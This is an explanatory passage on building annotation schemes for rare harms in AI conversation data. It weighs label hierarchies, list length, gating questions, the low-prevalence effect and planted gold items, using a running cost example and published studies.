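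*SafeAtlas-VL* also has two layers, with 55 fine classes under 15 broader categories, but it uses the fine layer mainly to find images. For each fine class, language models wrote ten keyword phrases and more than 150 scene descriptions. Another model compared these texts with a pool of 238 million images and assigned each match to the parent category. A description of a particular scene is a better search term than a word like "violence". But the guard models that Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained on the results learned only the 15 categories, so they cannot report which of the 55 finer harms an image shows.

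### From 20 candidate labels to nine options

The company in the running example can combine these structures. Suppose it groups its 20 candidate labels under seven headings and adds two residual options:

| Always on the screen | Appears after the annotator marks it |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | Adult sexual content; illegal sexual acts between adults |
| Sexual content involving minors | No narrower labels |
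| Hateful language | Slurs and dehumanising claims; praise for hate groups; threats against a group |
| Violence and threats | Threats against a person; graphic violence; praise for attacks; threats against a group (again) |
| Harassment | Bullying; stalking |
| Self-harm | Suicidal intent; instructions for self-harm; encouragement of eating disorders |
| Crime and weapons | Weapons of mass killing; other weapons; hacking; fraud; drug dealing; exposing private information |
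| Other harm | A box for a short description |
| Can't tell whether this is harmful | A box for the reason |

Each heading with narrower labels also has its own "other" option with a text box, and annotators can stop at the heading if they can't decide between the narrower labels. After marking any harm, they choose one of three severity levels based on what should happen next: count the case, send it to a specialist this week, or call someone now. Sexual content involving minors goes straight to the reporting team whatever its severity level.

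An annotator who does not recognise the threat about Friday's service as hateful language can mark violence and threats instead, choose a threat against a group, and select the highest level. The company still counts the case once, under hateful language, to keep its totals comparable with OpenAI's. A request to forge a loyalty card goes under "other" within crime and weapons, at the lowest level. If an annotator in India types "caste insult" under hateful language, whoever runs the store can create an entry for it with a permanent identifier, without changing the main screen.

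At 1.15 seconds per label and $20 an hour, showing all 20 labels on 100,000 passes would cost about $12,800, while showing nine options would cost $5,750. If annotators open the narrower labels on 6,000 conversations and spend ten seconds on each, that adds about $330, so the company saves roughly $6,700. The estimate is rough because a broad heading such as "crime and weapons" probably takes longer to consider than a narrow label.

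The company should save the narrowest label the annotator chose, the severity level and any text, even if its monthly report has only seven rows. If it saves only the heading, it will lose the count of threats, just as if it had merged the labels. Somebody also has to read the text boxes regularly, or a new harm will stay in "other" until it is common enough for people to notice without a taxonomy.

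## How many labels to show an annotator at once

The company in the running example could shorten its opening screen further, from nine options to three or even one. Annotators overlook fewer labels when the list is short. But if the remaining labels go to other people, each must also read the whole conversation, and reading usually takes longer than ticking boxes.

### All at once or one at a time

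Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Much Ado About Time*, measured this trade-off by having annotators label video clips of everyday life at home with 157 activities, such as running or opening a book. They grouped 138 of the activities by the object involved, so an annotator first ticked "interacting with a book" and only then saw the specific activities involving books. The 33 groups and the 19 remaining activities made 52 questions. Clips averaged 30 seconds, and annotators watched them at double speed.

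On 140 clips, the researchers varied how many questions an annotator answered after each viewing, from all 52 down to one. With one question per viewing, completing the list took 52 viewings of each clip.

| | All 52 questions at once | One question at a time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 45.0% | 56.3% |
| Precision | 86.4% | 81.0% |
| Total time per clip | 1.10 minutes | 8.61 minutes |

Recall dropped sharply once the list grew beyond five to seven questions, which is roughly the limit of short-term memory. Precision was better with the long list. Annotators who saw one question per clip answered "no" nearly every time and told the researchers that this worried them, so they may have started saying "yes" to doubtful cases.

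The researchers also fitted a formula for the time one viewing takes, in seconds, when it comes with Q questions:

T = 14.1 + 1.15Q

Watching a clip takes 14.1 seconds and each question adds 1.15 seconds. The running example's price per label is based on these figures. By this formula, 52 separate viewings should take 13 minutes. Annotators took 8.61 minutes, or about ten seconds per viewing, although the average clip lasts 15 seconds even at double speed. They seem to have hurried through the clips when they had only one thing to look for, which may be partly why they still missed 44% of the activities.

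Because the long list was so much quicker, the researchers could give the same clip to several people and count an activity as present if at least one of them ticked it. They estimated the result as follows:

expected recall = 1 − (1 − r)^(T/t)

Here r is the recall of one pass, t is the time it takes, and T is now the total time available, so T/t is the number of passes. An activity goes unmarked only if every annotator misses it. If two annotators each miss 55% of activities, together they should miss only about 30% (0.55 × 0.55) and find the other 70%.

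Repetition worked in practice. Five passes with all 52 questions shown at once took 6.3 minutes per clip and reached a recall of 85.3%. Asking one question at a time took 7.1 minutes and reached 66.7%, even though the researchers had improved that version by adding questions whose answer they knew to be "yes". Precision was similar, at 81.2% for the five passes and 83.0% for the single questions.

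A familiar list can also make annotators careless. When annotators saw the same 26 questions for every clip instead of a changing mix, recall fell from 62.0% to 55.2%. The researchers suspect that people felt they knew the list and stopped checking it. With only three questions, keeping them the same lowered recall by three points but saved enough time to make up for the loss. A content moderator who applies the same 20 labels all day is closer to the 26-question case.

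### Reading again or reading more

The expected-recall formula is too optimistic because it assumes that annotators' misses are independent. At a recall of 45%, it predicts that five passes will find 95% of activities, but five passes actually found 85.3%. The 45% and 85.3% figures may come from different clips, but the same problem appears within the repeated experiment. Three passes found 76.7%, which implies that each pass found about 38%. At that rate, two more should have raised the total to 91%. The activities that three people had overlooked were presumably harder to notice than average, so the next two people tended to overlook them too. Successive annotators are likely to overlook the veiled threat about Friday's service at the mosque for the same reason.

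A company looking for rare harms also has a choice that Sigurdsson and colleagues did not. They wanted every activity in a fixed set of clips, whereas the company has a million conversations and can spend each extra pass on a new one. Suppose its annotators find 45% of threats in one pass and 85% in five, and that in each pass they wrongly tick the threat label on 0.1% of harmless conversations. Its 100,000 passes would then produce:

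| | 20,000 conversations, read five times | 100,000 conversations, read once |
|---|---:|---:|
| Threats present | 6 | 30 |
| Threats marked | about 5 | about 14 |
| Harmless conversations marked | about 100 | about 100 |
| Precision | 5% | 12% |

Reading more conversations finds more than twice as many threats as rereading the same ones for the same money. Repeated reading is worth paying for when the company needs to be sure about particular conversations, as it does in a test set. After a single pass, about 16 threats would remain among the supposedly harmless conversations, and a classifier that caught one would seem to raise a false alarm.

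Most of the marks are wrong under either plan, so a second reader has to check them. At a minute each, checking the 105 conversations marked under the five-pass plan would take under two hours and cost about $35.

A majority vote would be a poor way to remove false alarms. If annotators' mistakes were independent, requiring three of the five annotators to tick the label would keep only about two of the six threats. Requiring two ticks would keep four or five, and almost no harmless conversation would get two by chance. But false alarms aren't independent. A joke about blowing up the office could easily fool several annotators, so the company would still need the second reader.

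Splitting the list between annotators takes even more annotator time. Someone who reads 300 conversations in an eight-hour day spends 96 seconds on each. At 1.15 seconds per label, 20 labels take 23 of those seconds and reading takes the other 73. If four people each read the conversation and answer for five labels, they need 315 seconds in total, so the budget that covers 100,000 conversations with the full list covers only about 30,000, which contain nine threats. Even if they caught all nine, they would find fewer threats than annotators who read all 100,000 with the full list and miss more than half.

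This argument depends on how long the items are. Splitting the list four ways more than triples the annotation time for the conversations, but it would less than double the time for a message that takes ten seconds to read. Sigurdsson and colleagues found the same pattern. On clips of 40 to 60 seconds, annotators with the full list reached a recall of 62.7% in 4.4 minutes, compared with 37.4% for annotators who saw five questions at a time. On clips shorter than 20 seconds, the number of questions shown at once made little difference.

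### Results from text and sound

The closest test on text came out partly the other way. Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang (2023), in *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations*, had people label 200 paragraphs from anti-vaccination websites with five broad concerns, such as health risks, and 19 narrower ones, such as harmful ingredients. They spent the same total amount on each design and compared individual annotators with labels that the researchers had agreed on themselves:

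| Design | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reading, flat list of narrow labels | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| One reading, broad and narrow labels together | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Five readings, each with a few related labels | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Five readings, each with a few random labels | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Broad labels first, narrow ones only after a "yes" | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Splitting the list into related groups raised recall by 17 points over the flat list for the same money. One likely reason is that a paragraph is quick to reread. Another is that the researchers equalised pay rather than time, so annotators earned about four cents per paragraph with short lists and about 22 with the full list. The single-reading results come from only seven to ten people per design.

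The advantage of short lists shrank when the researchers combined three annotators' answers. With a majority vote, a single reading with the whole hierarchy on the screen scored best on a measure that balances precision and recall. If a company splits its list, the comparison with random groups is probably more useful. Annotators did much better when related labels stayed together than when they were grouped at random, perhaps because "poor research" is easier to apply when "too little research" is next to it. By the same reasoning, threats against a group should appear with slurs and praise for hate groups, not with drug dealing.

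Studies of sound recordings also disagree. In *OpenMIC-2018*, Humphrey, Durand and McFee (2018) aimed to mark which of 20 instruments played in ten-second music clips. They first asked annotators about several instruments per clip, but the annotators agreed poorly and were unhappy with the work. The researchers then created a separate task for each instrument, so that one person would listen only for mandolins, for example, across many clips. The paper gives no figures for the abandoned version.

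*Crowdsourcing Multi-label Audio Annotation Tasks with Citizen Scientists* (Cartwright, Dove et al., 2019) compared two ways of having volunteers label street noise, a separate task for each label and a full list of labels, and favoured the full list. A related project, described in *SONYC Urban Sound Tagging (SONYC-UST)* (Cartwright, Mendez Mendez et al., 2019), therefore showed volunteers all 23 types of noise at once. Three people labelled each recording, and a type counted as present if any one of them ticked it. The method worked well for dogs and car horns, but volunteers had trouble telling one kind of powered saw from another.

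None of these experiments had labels as rare as threats. In the vaccine study, about 3% of the narrow labels that annotators saw were correct, roughly 100 times the prevalence of threats in the running example. Rarity itself also causes annotators to miss cases.

### Ticking boxes or answering every question

When all the labels are on one screen, annotators can either tick only those that apply or be required to answer "yes" or "no" to each. In a video annotation study, Sigurdsson and colleagues found that requiring answers to 26 questions at a time lowered recall from 63.3% to 55.7% and precision from 88.8% to 84.6%, even though forced answers should make people consider every label. The work also took over a third longer. They concluded that annotators do better to concentrate on the video and skim the questions.

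Survey researchers have often found the reverse. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, asked 4,581 American adults about 12 misfortunes, such as losing a job or filing for bankruptcy. Half of them ticked all that applied on a list, and the other half answered each item separately. The second group reported all 12 more often, by an average of eight percentage points. For example, 52% of them said that a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, compared with 36% of those who ticked a list. Lau and Kennedy regard the higher figures as more accurate, because few people would falsely report something like a bankruptcy.

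The effect isn't universal, though. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* (Lewis and Sauro, 2021) found no difference when both formats appeared as grids. In MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats*, people selected 54.1% of the items in either format, and 72% preferred ticking the items that applied, while 13% preferred answering every item. *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options* (Kaplan, Yu and Williams, 2025), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics experiment with 1,008 people, found that the gap depended on the question. Forced choice raised endorsement by 15 points for opinions about surveys but only three for apps people had used.

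The survey and video results are compatible if forced answers help mainly when people would otherwise stop too early. Survey respondents answer a short list once, about their own lives, and can say "yes" to many of the questions, whereas annotators go through the same long list for every item and nearly always answer "no". After a few hundred conversations, annotators probably click "no" 20 times by reflex, which takes attention away from the text.

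Forced answers also take longer. They added about 25 seconds over 38 items in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, and about 36 seconds over 52 questions in the video study, which is roughly two-thirds of a second per answer in both. For 20 labels and 100,000 passes, the extra time would cost the company about $7,500. Kaplan and colleagues suggest tick lists for facts and behaviour that few respondents will report, to spare people the effort.

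A serious weakness of tick lists is that an empty list may mean either "none of these" or "I didn't look". In the question about apps, 14.9% of people with a tick list marked nothing, close to the 16.0% in the other group who said "no" to everything, so most of the blanks were probably real answers. In a question about looking for work, 4.8% marked nothing but only 0.8% of the other group said "no" throughout, which suggests that most of the blanks were skipped questions. The company can reduce the ambiguity by replacing the "next" button with "none of these" whenever an annotator has ticked nothing. This records a decision without adding a click, though it doesn't prove that the annotator read the list.

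### Screen layout and label order

Layout can change the labels even when the list has only two of them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five screen designs for marking hate speech and offensive language in the same 3,000 tweets. Every design used the same definitions:

| Design | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---:|---:|
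| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators applied each label least often when both appeared on a single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the usual design. Some annotators may have ticked one label and moved on. Others may have thought too hard about the difference between the labels and chosen one when both applied. The researchers could not separate these explanations, and without agreed correct answers they could not tell whether the extra labels in the other designs were right.

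The differences also affected classifiers trained on the labels. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each design and tested the resulting models on labels from all five. The models trained on single-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 77.2%, while the other models scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, with the single-screen models in the middle. Kern and colleagues recommend using several designs in one project, so that the quirks of one design don't affect all the data.

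The two-screen designs also suggest a cheap compromise, in which the same annotator reads a conversation once and answers on two short screens. The company would pay for the extra clicks but not for a second reader. It could put sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm on the first screen and the remaining options on the second. We don't know whether this would help annotators find more threats, because about a quarter to a third of the tweets in this experiment received the hate speech label, far more than in ordinary traffic.

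The order of the labels matters too. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about it first and 39.3% when asked about it second. Lau and Kennedy found that people chose a personality trait 57% of the time when it was first on a list and 42% when it was last. That effect was unusually large. Across 21 surveys, the average gap between first and last place was three percentage points when people ticked items on a list and zero when they had to answer for each item.

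Shuffling the labels, as Sigurdsson and colleagues did, spreads this bias evenly. But *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) advises designers to keep everything in the same place, because searching the screen slows people down, and to avoid scrolling, which tires them. The company can spread the bias and still keep labels in place by giving each annotator a different, fixed order. If finding threats matters more than comparing how often different harms occur, it could instead put the labels for the most serious harms at the top for everyone.

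Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found that annotators' judgements also depend on what they have just read. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator who had scored several very subjective texts in a row reported giving lower scores to the next ones. A moderator who has just read ten explicit death threats may dismiss a veiled one. If each person reads the conversations in a different random order, at least the veiled threat won't follow those ten messages for everyone.

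### What a gating question saves and loses

Deng, Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable Multi-label Annotation*, used gating questions to mark 200 kinds of object in 20,000 images, a job that would otherwise have needed four million separate answers. They added 56 broad questions, such as whether the image contained an animal. If it didn't, annotators could skip the questions about dogs, cats and rabbits.

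Their program chose the next question by how many labels it would probably settle per second of answering time. A question about living organisms settled 25 labels on average but took eight seconds. One about mammals with claws or fingers settled only 12 but took three seconds, so the program ranked it higher. Questions that required some thought, such as whether the image showed school supplies, took up to three times as long as simple ones.

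The method cut annotation time by up to a factor of six and scored slightly better than asking about every object. But the test was a simulation based on real annotators' error rates and response times, and the correct answers came from an early pilot of the same method. If a broad question had caused annotators in the pilot to miss an object, the correct answers could omit it too, and the test would not count it as a miss. Strict quality control in the pilot presumably limited this problem, but the result is weak evidence that gates are safe for rare categories.

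A gate puts a ceiling on the recall of every label behind it:

recall of the narrow label = share of true cases that pass the gate × recall among those cases

Suppose 80% of threats pass an initial question about hateful language, and annotators then recognise 75% of those that pass. Of 30 threats, 24 pass and 18 receive the right label. Clearer definitions or more careful annotators at the second step could recover the six threats that annotators saw but missed, but not the six that the first question filtered out.

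A gate can also look reliable while it loses much of a rare category. If 100,000 conversations contain 170 hateful ones, including the 30 threats, a gate might let through 95% of the other hateful conversations but only half of the threats. Its overall recall would still be 87%. The company would have to measure recall for threats separately to notice the problem.

In the vaccine study, average recall was 0.66 with the gate and 0.71 when annotators saw the same groups of narrow labels for every paragraph. On the paragraphs that annotators labelled under both designs, recall was almost the same and precision was seven points higher with the gate. This suggests the gate itself caused the lost recall. Stureborg and colleagues attribute the higher precision to the gate removing irrelevant paragraphs, which raised the share of narrow labels that were correct from 3% to 13%.

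Gates also give annotators a reason to answer "no". Kern and colleagues cite surveys in which people gave false answers to make the questionnaire shorter. An annotator who earns a fixed amount per conversation will soon notice that every "yes" brings up more questions. Paying by the hour, or adding a small payment for the follow-up questions, would remove most of that incentive.

The company could ask two people the gating question and show the narrow labels if either says "yes". If their misses were independent, this would raise the share of threats that pass from 80% to 96%, but both people might well see nothing hateful in the message about Friday's service. A question such as "Could this put anyone in danger?" may catch that message, although it would take longer to answer. The company should also record any labels it didn't show as "not asked" rather than "no", or it will later train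 a classifier on answers that nobody gave.

The surest way to protect the most serious labels is to show them on every pass, without a gate. Showing the threat label on all 100,000 passes costs about $639. If annotators recognised 75% of the six threats that the gate would have stopped, the company would find four or five more threats, at about $142 each.

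## Why annotators miss rare labels and what reduces the misses

Annotators who see the threat label on every pass will still miss some threats, partly because they encounter so few. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also affects radiologists and airport screeners. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues measured it in 2005 using simulated luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

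### How rarity raises the threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons for a miss. Suppose each conversation strikes an annotator as more or less menacing. Harmless conversations mostly fall at the low end of this scale and threats at the high end, with some overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the annotator's sensitivity, or d′. The annotator applies the label to any conversation above a certain point, called the decision threshold. An annotator can miss a threat because they can't easily tell it from a joke (low sensitivity) or because they require more evidence than the conversation contains (a high threshold).

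Researchers calculate sensitivity from the two kinds of error:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed 16 drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. The drivers learned after every clip whether they had been right.

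| | Hazards in 50% of clips | Hazards in 4% of clips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Misses | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless clip | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The drivers could tell hazards from ordinary traffic about equally well in both sessions. But when hazards were rare, they wanted more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more hazards and raised fewer false alarms.

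A high threshold is sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. To keep the total cost of errors down, an annotator should mark a conversation only if what they see is at least this many times likelier in a threat than in a harmless conversation:

(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

At a prevalence of 0.03%, the first part, the ratio of harmless conversations to threats, is about 3,332. If both errors cost the same, and threats stood out only as clearly as the road hazards did, the best policy would miss more than 99% of threats. In the running example, though, a false alarm takes about $5 of a specialist's time. If a missed threat does $16,700 of damage, the difference in cost offsets the rarity, and annotators should mark anything that looks even slightly more like a threat than a harmless conversation. They can't be expected to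 guess this, so the company has to tell them how many false alarms it will accept for each extra threat they catch.

The company can probably accept quite a few. Its annotators marked 18 of 30 threats and 27 harmless conversations, which implies a d′ of 3.7. If impressions of menace follow a bell curve, the same annotators would get these results with lower thresholds:

| Threshold | Threats marked | Harmless conversations marked | Cost of a one-minute check of every mark |
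|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5 | 18 | 27 | $15 |
| 3.0 | 23 | 135 | $53 |
| 2.5 | 27 | 621 | $216 |

Lowering the threshold by the first step finds five more threats for $38, or under $8 each, compared with about $71 per extra threat for adding the label. The actual cost would probably be higher, because jokes and fiction can look exactly like threats and false alarms may rise faster than a bell curve predicts.

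### How strong the evidence is

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's thresholds for reporting a target were 1.80 between-person standard deviations higher when targets were rare (reported as −1.80 because the researchers subtract the low-prevalence figure from the high-prevalence one). Sensitivity did not change significantly. The threshold shifted more when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and the researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

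The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when small studies with unimpressive results go unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely explanation. They also had to exclude more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications reporting them did not give enough data. Even so, only a great many unpublished studies that found no shift would reduce an effect this large to zero.

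A bigger problem for the running example is that most of these experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, about 100 times the prevalence of threats. The best evidence on rarer targets comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2013), Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches and found that players were extremely bad at detecting the rarest items. Detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. The drivers missed 36.6% of hazards at a prevalence of 10% and 56.9% at 1%. If their misses rose by another 20 points with each further tenfold drop, they would miss nearly 90% at 0.03%. This extrapolation is crude, since each driver saw only five hazards in the 1% session, but it suggests that the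 60% recall in the running example may be optimistic.

Rarity also makes people stop looking sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that a searcher has a second threshold, for giving up, which drops when targets are rare. An annotator who expects to find nothing may skim a long conversation and never reach the threat in its last message. Lowering the decision threshold wouldn't prevent that miss, because the annotator never read the message.

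### When annotators widen a rare category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to apply a label too broadly. In a 2018 experiment by David Levari and colleagues, people judged whether coloured dots were blue while the share of blue dots gradually fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became scarce, people began to call purplish dots blue. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Levari's team called this prevalence-induced concept change.

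Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that which effect occurs depends largely on feedback. They repeated the dot experiment, but had each person judge one series with feedback after every dot and another without feedback. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people became less willing to call a dot blue if they had feedback and more willing if they did not.

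The researchers think people try to correct whatever change they notice. Someone without feedback notices that they are saying "blue" less often and suspects that they have become too strict. Someone with feedback sees that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, simply because most dots are purple, and becomes more careful about saying "blue".

Concept change occurs less consistently than the low-prevalence effect. When Lyu and colleagues used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots, participants who completed the series with feedback first stayed strict after the feedback stopped. Without feedback on each clip, the drivers showed no significant shift in either direction, missing 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones.

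People can become stricter about applying a label because somebody has told them how rare the target is. In a student experiment described below, people missed about half of the rare targets, even without feedback during the main task, because they knew from the start of each block how few to expect. Content moderators usually know that threats are rare, so they may also narrow a category, even though they rarely find out whether a label was right, which might seem to make widening more likely.

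A company therefore can't assume which way its annotators will drift. If they widen the category as threats become scarcer, the monthly count could stay level while the real number falls by half. The company can detect drift by giving annotators the same kinds of gold items each month and tracking misses and false alarms separately. The harmless gold items should include borderline cases, such as angry jokes, because annotators who widen the category will mislabel these first.

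### Why extra votes can increase misses

Taking the majority vote of several annotators, a common remedy for unreliable annotation, can increase the share of rare cases missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked at pictures of white blood cells and picked out blasts, which are cancerous. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more.

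If each annotator spots a threat with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two of three spot it is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If annotators vote independently and each has probability p of catching a rare item, a majority vote catches it more often than a single annotator when p is above one half and less often when p is below it. With a miss rate of 51.1%, p is 48.9%, and three votes raise the miss rate slightly, to 51.7%. The increase is larger for difficult cases. If each annotator has a 30% chance of recognising the message about Friday's service at the mosque, a majority of three would catch it 22% of the time, and a majority of seven only 13%. In a companion experiment where 25% of the cells were blasts, students usually recognised them, and extra votes reduced misses.

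Counting a label as present if any of three annotators marks it would catch the message 66% of the time. This produces more false alarms, but a second reader can remove those, whereas nobody rereads a threat that the majority didn't mark.

### Changing the gold items and asking for probabilities

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Users got immediate feedback on a third of the images, called gold items, and their answers on these determined the prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the other images for everyone, but the gold items contained either 20% or 50% blasts. Some people answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

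When 20% of the gold items were blasts, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When 50% of the gold items were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, although the images without feedback had not changed. The gold items had evidently changed how common the annotators thought blasts were.

Asking for probabilities reduced misses when the researchers combined nine people's answers. In the 20% condition, combining yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, while averaging probabilities missed far fewer. An annotator who thinks there is a 40% chance of a blast has to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, which hides their doubt from whoever combines the answers.

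The researchers also corrected the probabilities with a formula that they fitted to the gold items:

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = α × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the reported probability and f the corrected one. A positive β raises every estimate, and α determines how far apart the estimates are. In the 20% condition, correcting each person separately raised individuals' miss rate to about 60%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had seen too few gold items for a stable correction. But when they averaged these corrected answers and then corrected the average, the crowd missed only about 9% of blasts, with false alarms on about 3% of other cells. Before that last step, about three-quarters of the images with an average estimate between 29% and 43% were blasts. The group had found these images suspicious but had been too cautious to put the probability above one half.

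The correction also improved an image classifier trained on the labels. In the 20% condition, the classifier missed 24% of blasts when it was trained on the yes-or-no answers, and its miss rate was lowest when it was trained on the fully corrected labels.

These results are encouraging, but the task was a single question about pictures of cells, and 20% is more than 600 times the prevalence of threats. A false alarm rate of 3% would produce about 3,000 false alarms in 100,000 conversations. With nine annotators per conversation, the company's 100,000 passes would cover only about 11,000 conversations, with three threats among them. Using nine annotators is too expensive for searching ordinary traffic, though it could suit a test set.

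The corrected probabilities would also be too high for ordinary traffic. If a conversation gets a corrected probability of 75% when a fifth of the items are threats, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.4% when only 0.03% are. The company should therefore use the corrected probabilities to decide which conversations to reread first, not treat 50% as the cutoff for calling a conversation a threat.

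### Planting known threats

Gold items can also reduce misses if the company mixes extra threats into the ordinary work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattering the extra displays through the session worked about as well as grouping them in the middle.

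In a later experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback, probably because they made targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, since an annotator who misses a planted target won't otherwise know it was there. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system and screeners found the work more engaging.

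Planted items take up passes that annotators could have spent on real conversations. If 10% of the company's passes go to planted items, annotators read 90,000 real conversations containing 27 threats instead of 30. Recall then has to rise from 60% to 67% to find the same 18 threats. In Becker's fourth experiment, a quarter of the displays in the relevant block were planted, and detection of the more frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. On a fixed budget, a company that read a quarter fewer conversations would lose more threats than an improvement of that size would recover. Threats are much rarer than the letters were, so there may be more misses to recover, but planted items should probably be only a small share of the work.

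If gold items made up 10% of the conversations, an annotator who reads 300 a day would see 30 gold items. If six of those were threats, the annotator would see a threat in 2% of conversations. Ten annotators would need about 33 days to complete the 100,000 passes, so the company would need about 200 different threats to avoid showing anyone the same one twice. It can expect to find far fewer than that in its random sample, so it would have to get most of them elsewhere.

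Epping and colleagues advise measuring annotators' performance on a separate set of gold items with the same prevalence as ordinary traffic. At a prevalence of 0.03%, however, 10,000 such items would contain only three threats, so the company will have to measure recall on a set with many more threats and estimate the false alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

### Second readers, false feedback and warnings

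Breast-screening services often have two people read every scan. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked whether the second reader's time would be better spent on planted cases. In one condition, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person examined each image, and planted targets raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The first readers' workload was the same in both conditions.

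People probably found more targets with the planted cases, but they also raised more false alarms. When the targets were blurry discs that resembled tumours, false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, too few to rule out a modest benefit from planting fewer cases. At a 20% false-alarm rate, the company would have to recheck 20,000 harmless conversations, at a cost of about $6,700.

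It is also unclear how much a second reader helps. Kunar and colleagues cite an experiment by Wolfe's group as evidence that double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect, while Becker and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that it does not. Chen and Howe explain that two readers tend to miss the same targets.

Kunar and colleagues had people with no medical training look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. Those participants went on to miss fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. A company that lied to its annotators in this way would lose their trust once they compared the feedback they had received. It could get some of the same effect by showing them threats they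 had actually missed.

Warnings had less effect. Kosovicheva and colleagues told some drivers that people often overlook rare events and asked them to be careful, but they missed about as many hazards as the other drivers. Kunar and colleagues did reduce misses when they stressed the medical importance of finding cancers in mammograms. Both experiments were small, with 16 drivers in each group and 20 people in each mammogram condition. Explaining what happens after someone reports a threat takes almost no effort, so the company may as well do it.

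### Looking for several harms at once

The company's annotators are looking for about 20 harms, and practice at finding one may not help them find the others. In Becker's second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When all the planted displays contained one of the letters, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. When the planted displays were split 80% to 20% between the letters, students got better at finding both, but improved more on the more common one.

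Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at letters that resembled the one they had seen most often in the planted displays. They were also less likely to overlook a target completely, but planting did not significantly change how often they looked straight at a target without recognising it.

Similarity between targets matters in more realistic searches too. Chen and Howe describe a luggage experiment in which people found a rare tool more often when another tool was common. But water bottles in 44% of the bags did not help people find guns that appeared in 1%.

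These results suggest that planting bullying messages won't help annotators find threats against a group, and planting "I will kill you" may not prepare them for the message about Friday's service. The gold threats should include veiled ones, and people who know the targeted groups should help write them. The company could also plant mostly threats one week and mostly suicidal messages the next, always including some of each. Nobody has shown that this works for text, and a word or a tone may guide a reader differently from the shape of a letter.

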